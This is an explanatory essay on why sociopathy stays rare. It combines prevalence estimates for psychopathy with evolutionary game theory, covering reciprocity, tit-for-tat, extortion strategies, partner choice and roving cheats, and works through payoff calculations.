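# How repeated interaction selects against dishonest and harmful agents, and why sociopathy stays rare

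## What sociopathy is, how rare it is, and how evolution is modelled as a game

Sociopathy is the everyday word for a lasting pattern of deceit, exploitation of others and lack of remorse. Clinicians use narrower terms, and by most of their estimates a few per cent of adults or fewer fit them. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population of animals, people or computer programs, depending on how well they do against the other behaviours around them. In the simplest models, agents that take help and give none drive out everyone else. Human societies contain such people, but they have not driven out everyone else. Researchers have proposed several explanations: victims retaliate or leave, people hear about cheats' past behaviour, cheats get caught, and groups punish them.

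Linda Mealey's *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (1995) connects sociopathy with evolutionary game theory. Mealey took up the then fairly new idea that sociopathy is a life strategy that persists because it succeeds when few people follow it. Judging this idea requires knowing who counts as a sociopath and how many there are, as well as a little mathematics.

### Sociopathy, psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder

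"Sociopath" is not a diagnosis. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, told the online magazine Persuasion that the media and literature nonetheless vastly prefer the word.

Psychiatrists give the diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, which rests mainly on persistent antisocial conduct, such as lying, fighting and breaking the law. DSM-5, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association, describes a general disregard for other people that begins in childhood or adolescence and lasts into adulthood, and the patient must be at least 18. *Violence Under Control*, a study of women convicted of violent crimes, treats this description as a definition of psychopathy, which is a common mistake. DSM-5 also contains an alternative definition based on traits. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022)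 explains that this definition requires at least six of seven traits: manipulativeness, deceitfulness, callousness, hostility, irresponsibility, impulsivity and risk-taking. It classes psychopathy as a variant of the disorder, with low anxiety, little social withdrawal and a strong desire for attention.

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits: callousness, manipulation, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley largely shaped the modern idea in the 1940s, and he distinguished it from criminality. He identified psychopaths by a lack of emotion (no remorse, no nervousness, no capacity for love) behind a normal and often charming front, and some of them never broke the law. Most researchers now think the traits are a matter of degree. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022) write in *Is it good to be bad?*, a review of evolutionary explanations, that "we should consider all people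 to be more or less psychopathic", and that "psychopath" is a label for the far end of the scale.

### How the Psychopathy Checklist works

The standard instrument for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means the item clearly applies. The usual cut-off for a diagnosis of psychopathy is 30 out of 40. *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009) lists 18 of the items in four groups.

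| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation |
| Affective | lack of remorse; shallow emotion; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Lifestyle | need for stimulation; living off others; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
| Antisocial | poor control of behaviour; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; many kinds of crime |

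The other two items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marital relationships, count towards the total but belong to no group.

Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, note that it gives more weight to criminality than Cleckley did. The five antisocial items carry 10 of the 40 points, so a person who scores zero on all five can reach the 30 needed to qualify only with full marks on every other item. A lifelong swindler with a quiet childhood and a clean record would hardly ever qualify. This is a problem for an evolutionary question, because cheats who are never caught may matter most to the theory.

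Surveys can use a 12-item screening version, which takes less time and doesn't require case files. Its cut-off is 18, and a score of 13 marks possible, or "subclinical", psychopathy. On the full checklist, researchers use 25 for this looser category, but some European studies use 25 as the cut-off for psychopathy itself. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one of 35 participants reached 30 and another four scored between 25 and 29, so using 25 instead of 30 raises the count from one to five.

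### How many people qualify

Ene and colleagues give the familiar estimates that psychopathy affects about 1 to 3 per cent of the general population and 20 to 30 per cent of prisoners, though both figures are less certain than they appear.

In the main meta-analysis of the general population, Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 people and estimated prevalence at 4.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9). Individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, however, so the average does not mean much. Nine of the 15 studies used self-report questionnaires. Where clinicians had rated people with the PCL-R or its screening version, the estimate fell to 1.2 per cent (0 to 3.7).

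The evidence for even the 1.2 per cent figure is weak. One of the samples behind it consists of 203 American managers and executives, who don't represent the general public. The 2022 paper by Sanz-García and colleagues looked only at the three studies that had applied the validated cut-offs to community samples, which found rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 per cent, for a weighted average of 0.27. The 0.9 per cent comes from a sample of 224 Canadian men that excluded anyone with antisocial personality disorder, and so excluded the men most likely to score high. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), a British survey by the group behind the prison study, assessed 638 people and reported 0.6 per cent. That figure counts everyone who scored 13 or more on the screening version. At the stricter cut-off of 18, the rate is about 0.1 per cent, which in a survey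 of this size must come from very few respondents.

The Spanish study gave 682 adults a general personality questionnaire and translated six rival definitions of psychopathy into patterns of answers. Depending on the definition, between 0 and 1 per cent qualified, with an average of 0.55 per cent. The agreement across definitions is reassuring, but psychology students recruited the participants from their own relatives and friends, and a person who exploits and alienates his family seems less likely to end up in such a sample. Twelve of the 15 studies in the meta-analysis also used non-random samples, and at least one study of working adults set its threshold at a fixed distance above the average, which largely determines in advance how many people qualify.

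Household surveys also miss people in prison, but this probably isn't why psychopathy looks rare. When Coid and colleagues drew their sample in 1997, the prisons of England and Wales held 61,944 people, about 4,600 of whom would have reached the cut-off at the rates they found. The two countries had roughly 40 million adults at the time, so even a rate of 0.1 per cent outside prison would mean some 40,000 people. If these rough numbers are anywhere near right, most people who would reach the cut-off are outside prison.

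Published rates of psychopathy in prisons range from 3 to 73 per cent across countries. Much of the research used male prisoners from high- and medium-security institutions in North America, where high scorers are likely to be concentrated. Coid and colleagues instead drew a sample from every prison in England and Wales and assessed 496 people. They found psychopathy in 7.7 per cent of the men and 1.9 per cent of the women. The average man scored 15, half of what a diagnosis requires. Some argue that British raters should use a lower cut-off because the same score reflects more severe psychopathy in Britain than in North America. Hare and others reject this, and the survey kept the cut-off at 30. *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* reports a similar rate in Canada, 7.49 per cent among 590 people in forensic psychiatric care.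 The meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues gives 15 to 25 per cent for male prisoners and 10 to 12 per cent for female prisoners, but selected samples predominate in the literature it draws on. The 20 to 30 per cent given in textbooks is probably too high for an ordinary prison.

Antisocial personality disorder is far more common in prisons than psychopathy. *Mental and physical health morbidity among people in prisons* (Favril, Rich and colleagues, 2024) reports a pooled rate of 40.4 per cent, and 45.8 per cent among men. The pooled studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 1 to 80 per cent. If 45.8 per cent of male prisoners have the disorder and 7.7 per cent, the English and Welsh rate, reach a PCL-R score of 30, then more than four in five of the men with the disorder fall short of psychopathy, even if every man who reaches 30 also has the disorder.

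Based on clinicians' ratings, the best guess is that about 1 per cent of the general population, or somewhat less, score high for psychopathy, but the estimate is too rough for decimal places to mean much. It is an estimate of how many people have high scores, not of how many belong to a separate kind. In the British household survey, most people had no psychopathic traits at all, and among the rest, numbers fell as scores rose, with only a small group at the severe end. Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave a self-report questionnaire to 289 people chosen to match the American adult population and found that scores followed a bell curve. The difference is probably due to the instruments, since the American questionnaire also measures boldness, which most people have to some degree.

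### Cooperation as a game

Game theorists reduce a dealing between two agents to a set of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma each agent either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Four letters stand for the results:

- T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator.
- R, the reward, is the payoff for mutual cooperation.
- P, the punishment, is the payoff for mutual defection.
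- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a cooperator gets from a defector.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because T is larger than R and P is larger than S. But two agents who both defect end up worse off than two who cooperate, because R is larger than P.

The donation game is the simplest version. The helper loses c and the other player gains b, where b is greater than c. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. If an hour of one neighbour's time saves the other neighbour three hours, then b = 3 and c = 1, which gives T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

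Getting from one encounter to evolution takes a rule for how strategies spread. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied it in 1978, and its name today is the replicator equation. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* writes it as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i, fᵢ is the payoff of that strategy in the current mix, and φ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below, in proportion to the difference. Growth can represent reproduction or, among people, imitation. The equation has no mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. An extended version adds a small rate at which one strategy gives rise to another.

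John Maynard Smith and George Price had introduced a companion idea in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy: a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. For games between two players there is a simple test. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, one of these conditions holds:

1. A earns more against A than B earns against A.
2. A and B earn the same against A, but A earns more against B than B earns against B.

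A rare newcomer meets almost only residents, so whether it spreads depends on how its payoff against them compares with the payoff residents get against each other. Its few meetings with other newcomers matter only if those two payoffs are equal.

### Why defectors win when nobody meets twice

Suppose cooperators and defectors in one large population are paired at random for a single donation game, then paired again with strangers. If x is the share of cooperators, everyone meets a cooperator with probability x and so receives bx on average. Cooperators also lose c by donating, so their average payoff is bx − c, while that of defectors is bx.

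The difference is c, and x has dropped out of it. With b = 3 and c = 1 the numbers are these:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Defectors are ahead by 1 in every row, while the average sinks from row to row. The average payoff is (b − c)x, and putting it into the replicator equation gives

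dx/dt = −c x (1 − x)

which is negative for any mix of the two types. The benefit b has vanished altogether. Making help ten times as valuable would do nothing to save the helpers, because defectors receive it just as often. Nor does a good start help much. A population that begins with 99 per cent cooperators is down to about 40 per cent after 5 units of time and below half a per cent after 10.

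The stability test leads to the same conclusion. Defection is evolutionarily stable because, against a defector, another defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −1. Cooperation is not stable, since a defector earns 3 against a cooperator and another cooperator earns only 2. The same is true in larger groups. *Replicator Dynamics* gives an example in which students pool their coffee and share the pot equally. Those who bring coffee pay 1 for it, but everyone who attends drinks the same amount, so bringing coffee always earns exactly 1 less than coming without any.

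The result depends on assumptions that are unrealistic for people: partners come at random and never meet again, nobody knows anyone's record, and nobody can refuse a partner or retaliate. Suppose instead that cooperators receive help worth b in a fraction p of their encounters and defectors in a smaller fraction q, while cooperators still lose c each time. Cooperators then do better than defectors when b(p − q) > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, p must exceed q by more than a third, so 80 per cent against 40 is enough, but 80 against 50 is not. Under random one-shot pairing p and q are equal, and no value of b is large enough.

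This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. Why do harmful agents not take over, as the model predicts they will, and why do they not disappear? A mechanism that kept cooperators ahead at every mix of cooperators and defectors would answer the first question, but it would also drive defectors out, just as the simple model drives out cooperators. It would therefore predict a world with no sociopaths, whereas surveys find that some exist.

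### A defector is not a sociopath

A defector in these models always takes help and never gives it, whereas a person who scores 30 on the PCL-R keeps some agreements and breaks others. People with that score can also differ a lot from one another, since two of them can each reach 30 with full marks on fifteen items and have only ten of those items in common. A model in which defectors settle at 1 per cent of the population therefore does not predict the prevalence of psychopathy, even if the numbers match.

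The donation game also leaves out active harm. Its defectors only fail to help, whereas sociopaths often do damage. We can include this by having every defector inflict a loss h on whomever it meets. Under random pairing, cooperators and defectors meet defectors equally often, so both lose h(1 − x) on average and the gap between their payoffs is still c. The average payoff falls, possibly by a lot, but the harm does not slow the spread of defectors. It would do so only if it fell more heavily on defectors than on cooperators, and nothing in a single meeting between strangers makes that happen.

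## Meeting the same partner again: how retaliation makes cheating unprofitable

The victim of a cheat can withhold help if the two meet again, but can do little otherwise. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual when the favour is likely to be returned, and can work against individuals who take favours and return none. He applied this to the warning calls of birds, cleaning symbioses (in which one animal picks parasites off another) and human behaviour. In his account, everyone has tendencies both to help and to cheat, and friendship, gratitude, suspicion and guilt help to regulate them. Biologists now use the term direct reciprocity for helping another agent because the two will meet again.

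The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton analysed this in 1981 as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After every round, the same two agents play another with probability w, so a partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or 10 rounds if w = 0.9. Their main example of a reciprocator was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a 2026 paper, reports that tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it resumes cooperation when the partner does, and other players can easily work out what it is doing.

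### How likely the next round has to be

In the donation game, two reciprocators help each other in every round, and each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) over the partnership. A defector who meets a reciprocator gets b in the first round and nothing after that. So a rare defector among reciprocators does worse than they do if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

Suppose helping a partner lowers your own payoff by c = 1 and raises theirs by b = 3. Cheating a partner who retaliates is then unprofitable if w, the chance of another round, exceeds one third. At w = 0.9, a lone defector among reciprocators earns an average of 3 per partnership, while the reciprocators earn 20 with each other.

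This is a special case of the earlier condition b(p − q) > c, where p and q are the fractions of encounters in which cooperators and defectors receive help. Among reciprocators, p is 1. A defector gets help in one round out of an average of 1/(1 − w), so q is 1 − w. The difference is w, so the condition becomes bw > c.

Sociopaths do not cheat every time, so it also matters whether occasional cheating is profitable. Suppose an agent defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating. He saves c in that round. In the next round, if there is one, his partner withholds b, and after that both cooperate again. The single defection is profitable only if c is larger than wb, the same condition as before. With the numbers above, he saves 1 and loses 2.7 on average.

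The argument assumes that neither agent knows which round is the last. If both know, neither can retaliate after the last round, so each expects the other to defect in it. Then there is no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A cheat who leaves for a new partner after one round also escapes retaliation.

Retaliation does not deter a sufficiently impulsive person. If he values the next round at only a third of the present one, he will act as if w were 0.3 rather than 0.9, which is below the threshold, and he will cheat. Retaliation still leaves him worse off, and selection in these models depends on his actual payoff, whether or not he foresaw it. Researchers have tested this more directly by matching tit-for-tat against the strategies of psychopathic students.

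When partners can retaliate, more harmful cheating is easier to deter, although active harm made no difference to the spread of defectors in one-shot meetings. Suppose that defecting also inflicts a loss h on the partner, and that reciprocators retaliate in kind. A player who defects once now loses b + h in the next round, so the condition relaxes to w > c/(b + h). With h = 1, a one-quarter chance of meeting again is enough.

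### Why the outcome is all or nothing

Reciprocators can hold their ground once they are common, but a lone reciprocator among defectors helps once, gets nothing and ends up 1 behind. Let x be the share of reciprocators in a population paired at random. Their average payoff per partnership is x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c, and that of defectors is xb. Reciprocators are ahead when

x > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

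For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 this comes to 0.1/1.8, or about 5.6 per cent.

| Share of reciprocators | Reciprocators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19.79 | 2.97 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1% | −0.79 | 0.03 |

Above the threshold, reciprocators spread until no defectors are left, and below it they die out. With these numbers, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(18x − 1), where x is the share of reciprocators. The last factor is the gap between the two payoffs. It grows with x, so defectors are furthest behind when they are rarest. A minority of defectors would be stable only if defectors did better than reciprocators when rare and worse when common. Tit-for-tat therefore explains why defectors need not take over, but on its own it predicts that none survive.

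The threshold is low only because partnerships are long. At w = 0.5, it is 50 per cent. Reciprocators can start from far smaller numbers if they mix mainly with one another. In a population of almost all defectors, who earn about 0, a reciprocator with just 5 per cent of his partnerships among other reciprocators earns 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.05. This small advantage is enough for reciprocators to become more common.

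Tit-for-tat is not quite evolutionarily stable, even when w is well above c/b. In a population of reciprocators, an unconditional cooperator earns exactly as much as the reciprocators do, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance, and defectors can later return to exploit them.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

The analysis so far assumes that nobody makes mistakes, and tit-for-tat works badly when players do. Suppose two players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other copies that defection while the first copies the other's cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting, and each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2. Only a second mistake can end this, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare and players are as likely to defect by mistake as to cooperate by mistake,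 then in a very long partnership they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter in mutual defection. They lose half the value of cooperating, and making mistakes rarer does not help, because the mistakes that restore cooperation become rarer too.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published two repairs, in 1992 and 1993. The first is generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with some probability g. If g is one half, an accident leads to one act of retaliation on average before a player forgives. Too much generosity makes cheating profitable, though. A defection still saves c, but the partner now withholds b only with probability 1 − g, so g has to stay below 1 − c/(wb). For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, that limit is 63 per cent.

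The second repair is win-stay lose-shift. It repeats its last move after a good result (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S), so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Suppose both players use this strategy and one defects by accident. In the next round, the defector repeats the move because it did well, and the victim switches to defection because it did badly. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation in the second round after the accident.

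Win-stay lose-shift also keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator once an accidental defection has revealed one. This stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common, which would let defectors spread again by exploiting them.

Both repairs help defectors. The table compares the strategies at b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, assuming no mistakes. In every row, two players using the same strategy earn 20 each.

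| Strategy | A lone defector earns from it | It loses to a defector | Share it needs to spread among defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 0.5) | 16.5 | 5.5 | 61% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 15.8 | 5.3 | 56% |

Defectors still cannot invade, but the margin is much smaller, and neither of the forgiving strategies could get started in a population of defectors without help. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found this in simulations of finite populations whose members imitate successful players. When the only strategies were unconditional defection and win-stay lose-shift, the population could stay stuck in defection for a long time. When tit-for-tat was added, it undermined the defectors, and win-stay lose-shift then replaced it.

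Researchers have not agreed on a best strategy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings they tried. Longer memory may help. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. A tiny fraction of them cooperate with copies of themselves and never end up behind a partner. According to the paper, these strategies withstand rivals at any population size and any ratio of benefit to cost.

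### Extortion

Tit-for-tat soon stops helping a player who always defects. A subtler exploiter would give just enough to keep the partner cooperating. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that some simple strategies can force an unfair split on a partner, which game theorists had long assumed was impossible.

The donation game has an easy example. An extortioner answers each act of help with help 60 per cent of the time and never helps after a defection. Suppose his partner helps in a fraction y of the rounds. In the long run the extortioner helps in 0.6y of them. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs per round are:

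- extortioner: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y
- partner: 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y

The extortioner earns three times as much as the partner whatever the partner does, because y cancels out of the ratio. The partner can change only the total they split. Each act of help costs him 1 and brings back 1.8 on average, so his best reply is to help every time. He then earns 0.8 and the extortioner 2.4, while two fair cooperators would earn 2 each. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, but it returns every favour, so its ratio is 1. An extortioner must return more than a third of favours, or his partner gains nothing by helping.

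Press and Dyson proved the general result for strategies that choose a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. They called these strategies zero-determinant because the player chooses probabilities that make a determinant in the proof equal zero. Remembering more rounds does not help the partner. With the commonly used payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), an extortioner who makes his gain over mutual defection three times his partner's can reach about 3.73 per round, while the partner gets 1.91.

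They also simulated a partner who keeps making small changes to his strategy and retains those that raise his score. In every run, he ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner, although they did not prove that this must always happen. A partner who understands that he is being extorted can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both their scores, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. He gains nothing by refusing if the extortioner never changes his strategy.

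### Why extortion fails against its own kind

A strategy that never scores less than its partner can still be selected against. When two extortioners meet, each returns only 60 per cent of the other's favours, so the favours dwindle and both end up with 0. This happens more often as extortion spreads. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also both end up with 0, but tit-for-tat players earn 2 per round with each other. Against win-stay lose-shift, the extortioner in the example earns 0.92 per round to his partner's 0.31, but he still does worse than the other players in that population, who earn 2.

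Hilbe and colleagues calculated that win-stay lose-shift earns more than extortion in any population of more than 1 + χ players, where χ is the extortioner's multiple. For a multiple of 3, that means more than four players. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, extortion did well only in very small populations, up to about 10 players with their parameters.

Generous strategies do much better than extortionate ones in evolving populations. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous strategies that work as the reverse of extortion. When the two players earn less than they would from mutual cooperation, the generous player bears more of the loss. Simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion and could use only zero-determinant strategies evolved, on average, to generosity. When the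 simulations allowed all strategies that remember one round, larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as would be expected by chance.

These generous strategies still limit what a defector can gain. In a large population, a robust one can lose at most about twice as much as its partner, relative to mutual cooperation. One that loses one and a half times as much helps an unconditional defector in only 2 rounds out of 11, so the defector earns 0.55 per round. The generous player loses 0.18 per round in that match but earns 2 per round with its own kind. It can spread because it loses only narrowly to cheats and does well with everyone else.

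The two groups disagree somewhat about which strategy wins. Hilbe and colleagues found that selection in larger populations favoured strategies close to win-stay lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin identified strategies that can displace it, and they note that the ranking depends on population size, mutation rate and the available strategies. Both groups agree that extortion fails except in very small populations.

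### When extortion still pays

In very small populations, an agent succeeds by doing better than its few rivals. An extortioner who earns 2.4 and leaves his only rival with 0.8 wins, even if both would have earned nearly as much or more by cooperating. In a large population, holding down one partner helps him little because he has many other competitors.

Extortion can also succeed when the two sides come from separate populations, because extortioners on the same side never have to deal with each other. Hilbe and colleagues mention hosts and their microbes, buyers and sellers, and rulers and subjects. The side that evolves more slowly has the advantage, because the faster side adapts to it and ends up cooperating on bad terms. In one of their simulations, the slow side took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. If both sides evolve at the same pace, neither can extort the other.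 The slow side must also resist the temptation to defect outright once its partners always cooperate, because they would soon learn to stop cooperating.

A third route is recognition. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortionate strategies can be stable if they can recognize their own kind, because they can then exploit outsiders without exploiting each other.

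Extortioners can also survive as a minority among unconditional cooperators. At b = 3 and c = 1, extortioners who claim a multiple of 3 make up one third of the mixture. When they are rarer than that, they find plenty of victims and spread, and when they are more common, they meet each other too often and decline. Unlike the contest between tit-for-tat and defection, this one keeps some exploiters in the population. But the mixture isn't robust, because both types earn 1.6 per round and a newcomer who always defects would earn 2.

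Two experiments with human players conflict on whether extortion is profitable, so the evidence is weak either way. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes the only earlier published test, a laboratory study by Hilbe and others. People in that study gave in to extortion to some extent, but they cooperated only half as often as they did with a generous partner, so generosity was more profitable. The 2015 paper reports the opposite result and suggests that people in the earlier study may not have had enough opportunity to learn that giving in earned them more. If that is right, victims tend to resist extortion less the longer the relationship lasts.

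### Inferring a partner's motives

All the strategies above react to moves. People also consider why someone acted, and respond differently to an accident, a justified refusal and selfishness. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer agent that does something similar, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by the probability B that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. Helping is therefore worth bB − c to the agent, so it helps when B > c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1, B must be more than one third.

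The agent starts with B at 50 per cent and updates it by Bayes' rule after every move, which raises the probability of the types that were likely to act as the partner did. Suppose the only other types are selfish players and unconditional altruists, each starting at 25 per cent, and players choose at random 2.5 per cent of the time. If a partner refuses to help on the first move, B falls to about 2 per cent, because a fellow reciprocator would almost certainly have helped. But if the agent has just refused, the partner's refusal could well be a reciprocator's retaliation, and B rises from 50 to about 66 per cent. Tit-for-tat would answer either refusal by refusing.

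The researchers first tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in randomly generated games. The costs, benefits and options changed every time, so fixed rules like tit-for-tat could not play. In populations of 10, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met at least three times, while selfish players won when they met less often. With nine meetings, the Bayesian Reciprocator stayed ahead until about 30 per cent of moves were errors.

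They then entered the Bayesian Reciprocator in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 100. Its rivals were unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, an extortion strategy and Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates again. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, unconditional defection was the most common strategy unless errors were rare and the benefit of helping was high. With it, cooperation spread under a much wider range of conditions, and the Bayesian Reciprocator was usually the most common strategy. Cooperation among the older strategies broke down once more than 10 per cent of moves were errors, but the Bayesian Reciprocator sustained it at two to three times that rate. Unconditional defection still won when games were very short, when errors were very frequent or when the recipient gained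 little more than the helper gave up.

The designers included every rival the agent would face in its list of possible types, so it never had to identify a type that was not on the list. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied the 50 per cent starting belief and got similar results, but they left it to future work to have the agent learn its starting beliefs or discover new types. They argue that nobody can fake being a reciprocator without behaving like one, but this holds only while the behaviour lasts. Once the agent is nearly certain that a partner is a reciprocator, it attributes a defection to error more readily than at the start, which gives a patient cheat a reason to behave well first. None of the rivals in the tournament was designed to win trust and then abuse it.

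## Leaving bad partners, and cheats who move on first

A victim who retaliates by withholding help still has a cheat for a partner. People can often do better by leaving a cheat, or refusing to partner with him at all, and dealing with someone else. Biologists call this partner choice. A cheat can lose more than one partner's help this way, because the people who remain available to him are often cheats themselves. But cheats can also leave, and one who does so before his victim can respond avoids retaliation.

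### How leaving sorts cooperators together

The psychologist Athena Aktipis analysed a very simple version in 2004. An agent that follows her Walk Away strategy cooperates, stays with a partner who does the same and leaves one who defects. It never retaliates and does not have to remember anyone. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis compares the strategy to a foraging rule of staying while things are good and leaving otherwise. When groups of agents follow it, cooperation can become more advantageous than defection and take over a population of defectors.

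For example, suppose people play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone leaves a partner who defects, so only pairs of cooperators last. Outside events break up a tenth of those pairs after each round (w = 0.9). Everyone without a partner enters a pool and gets a new partner at random before the next round, with no loss of payoff.

The pool of people looking for partners fills up with defectors because nobody stays with them. If half the population cooperates, only 24 per cent of the people in the pool are cooperators, so defectors mostly meet each other. Cooperators receive help in 76 per cent of rounds and defectors in 24 per cent. That gap of 52 points is well above the 33 that cooperators need under the condition b(p − q) > c.

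| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn per round | Defectors earn per round |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.97 | 2.74 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1% | −0.74 | 0.03 |

If people couldn't leave their partners, defectors would be ahead by 1 in every row. When they can leave, cooperators are ahead as long as they make up between about 9 and about 91 per cent of the population. Below that range, cooperators lose because they seldom find each other. Above it, they lose because most people in the pool are cooperators whose last partnership has just ended, so a defector finds a new victim in most rounds.

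When cooperators leave defectors, the population in this model therefore settles at about 9 per cent defectors, whereas tit-for-tat eliminates defectors once reciprocators are common enough. If partnerships last 100 rounds on average instead of 10, cooperators rarely need a new partner, and the share of defectors falls below 1 per cent.

### Markets for partners

In 1994, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that biologists treat partner choice as a market. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) restates their idea that an organism may reject a beneficial exchange because another partner offers a better one, and that this possibility alone can stabilise trade in which cheating would otherwise be advantageous.

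Marine cleaner fish are a well-studied case. They eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but would rather bite off the clients' mucus (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). A client can respond by chasing the cleaner or leaving. Cheating is less of a problem in other biological markets. For example, ants that feed on a plant's nectar protect the plant just by foraging on it, so they gain nothing by withholding protection.

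Choice also affects how much each partner has to give. In *Polistes* and other paper wasps, subordinate females help a dominant female raise her young. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* reports a field experiment in which researchers removed 32 nests and all the residents of each except one recently joined female. At least 24 of the 32 females joined other nests or started new ones with others. When subordinates had more such options, they foraged less for their group. Market theory predicts this, because dominant females who compete for helpers have to accept less work from each.

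Being able to leave also weakens extortion. A victim who gives in to the extortioner of the previous section earns 0.8 per round, against 2 with a fair partner. Over ten rounds he earns 8 by staying, so leaving is better if he can find a fair partner in fewer than six rounds, even if he earns nothing while he looks. An extortioner can therefore demand much more from a partner who has nowhere to go.

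Competition for partners rewards people for being generous, but also for seeming generous until the partnership begins. Superficial charm, an item on the PCL-R, could help a cheat get chosen.

### The cheat who moves on first

In 1991, Lee Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson described a strategy they called Rover, a cheat that exploits the cooperators in one place and then moves to another. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar analysed the same danger for mobile animals in 1993. Leimar and McNamara explain that partner switching can make cheating more effective, because a cheat can exploit a series of partners in quick succession.

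Whether this pays depends on how long he takes to find them. Suppose a cheat exploits a cooperator once, gains b, and then needs s rounds to find the next victim. Each victim takes up 1 + s rounds, so he earns b/(1 + s) per round. A cooperator in a lasting partnership earns b − c. Cheating pays better if

b/(1 + s) > b − c, which simplifies to s < c/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, a cheat earns more than a cooperator only if he spends less than half a round, on average, finding each victim. A cheat who finds every victim immediately earns 3 per round, while a cooperator earns 2. If half the cheat's victims each take a round to find and the other half take no time, he also earns 2. If every victim takes one round to find, he earns 1.5, and if every victim takes nine, he earns only 0.3.

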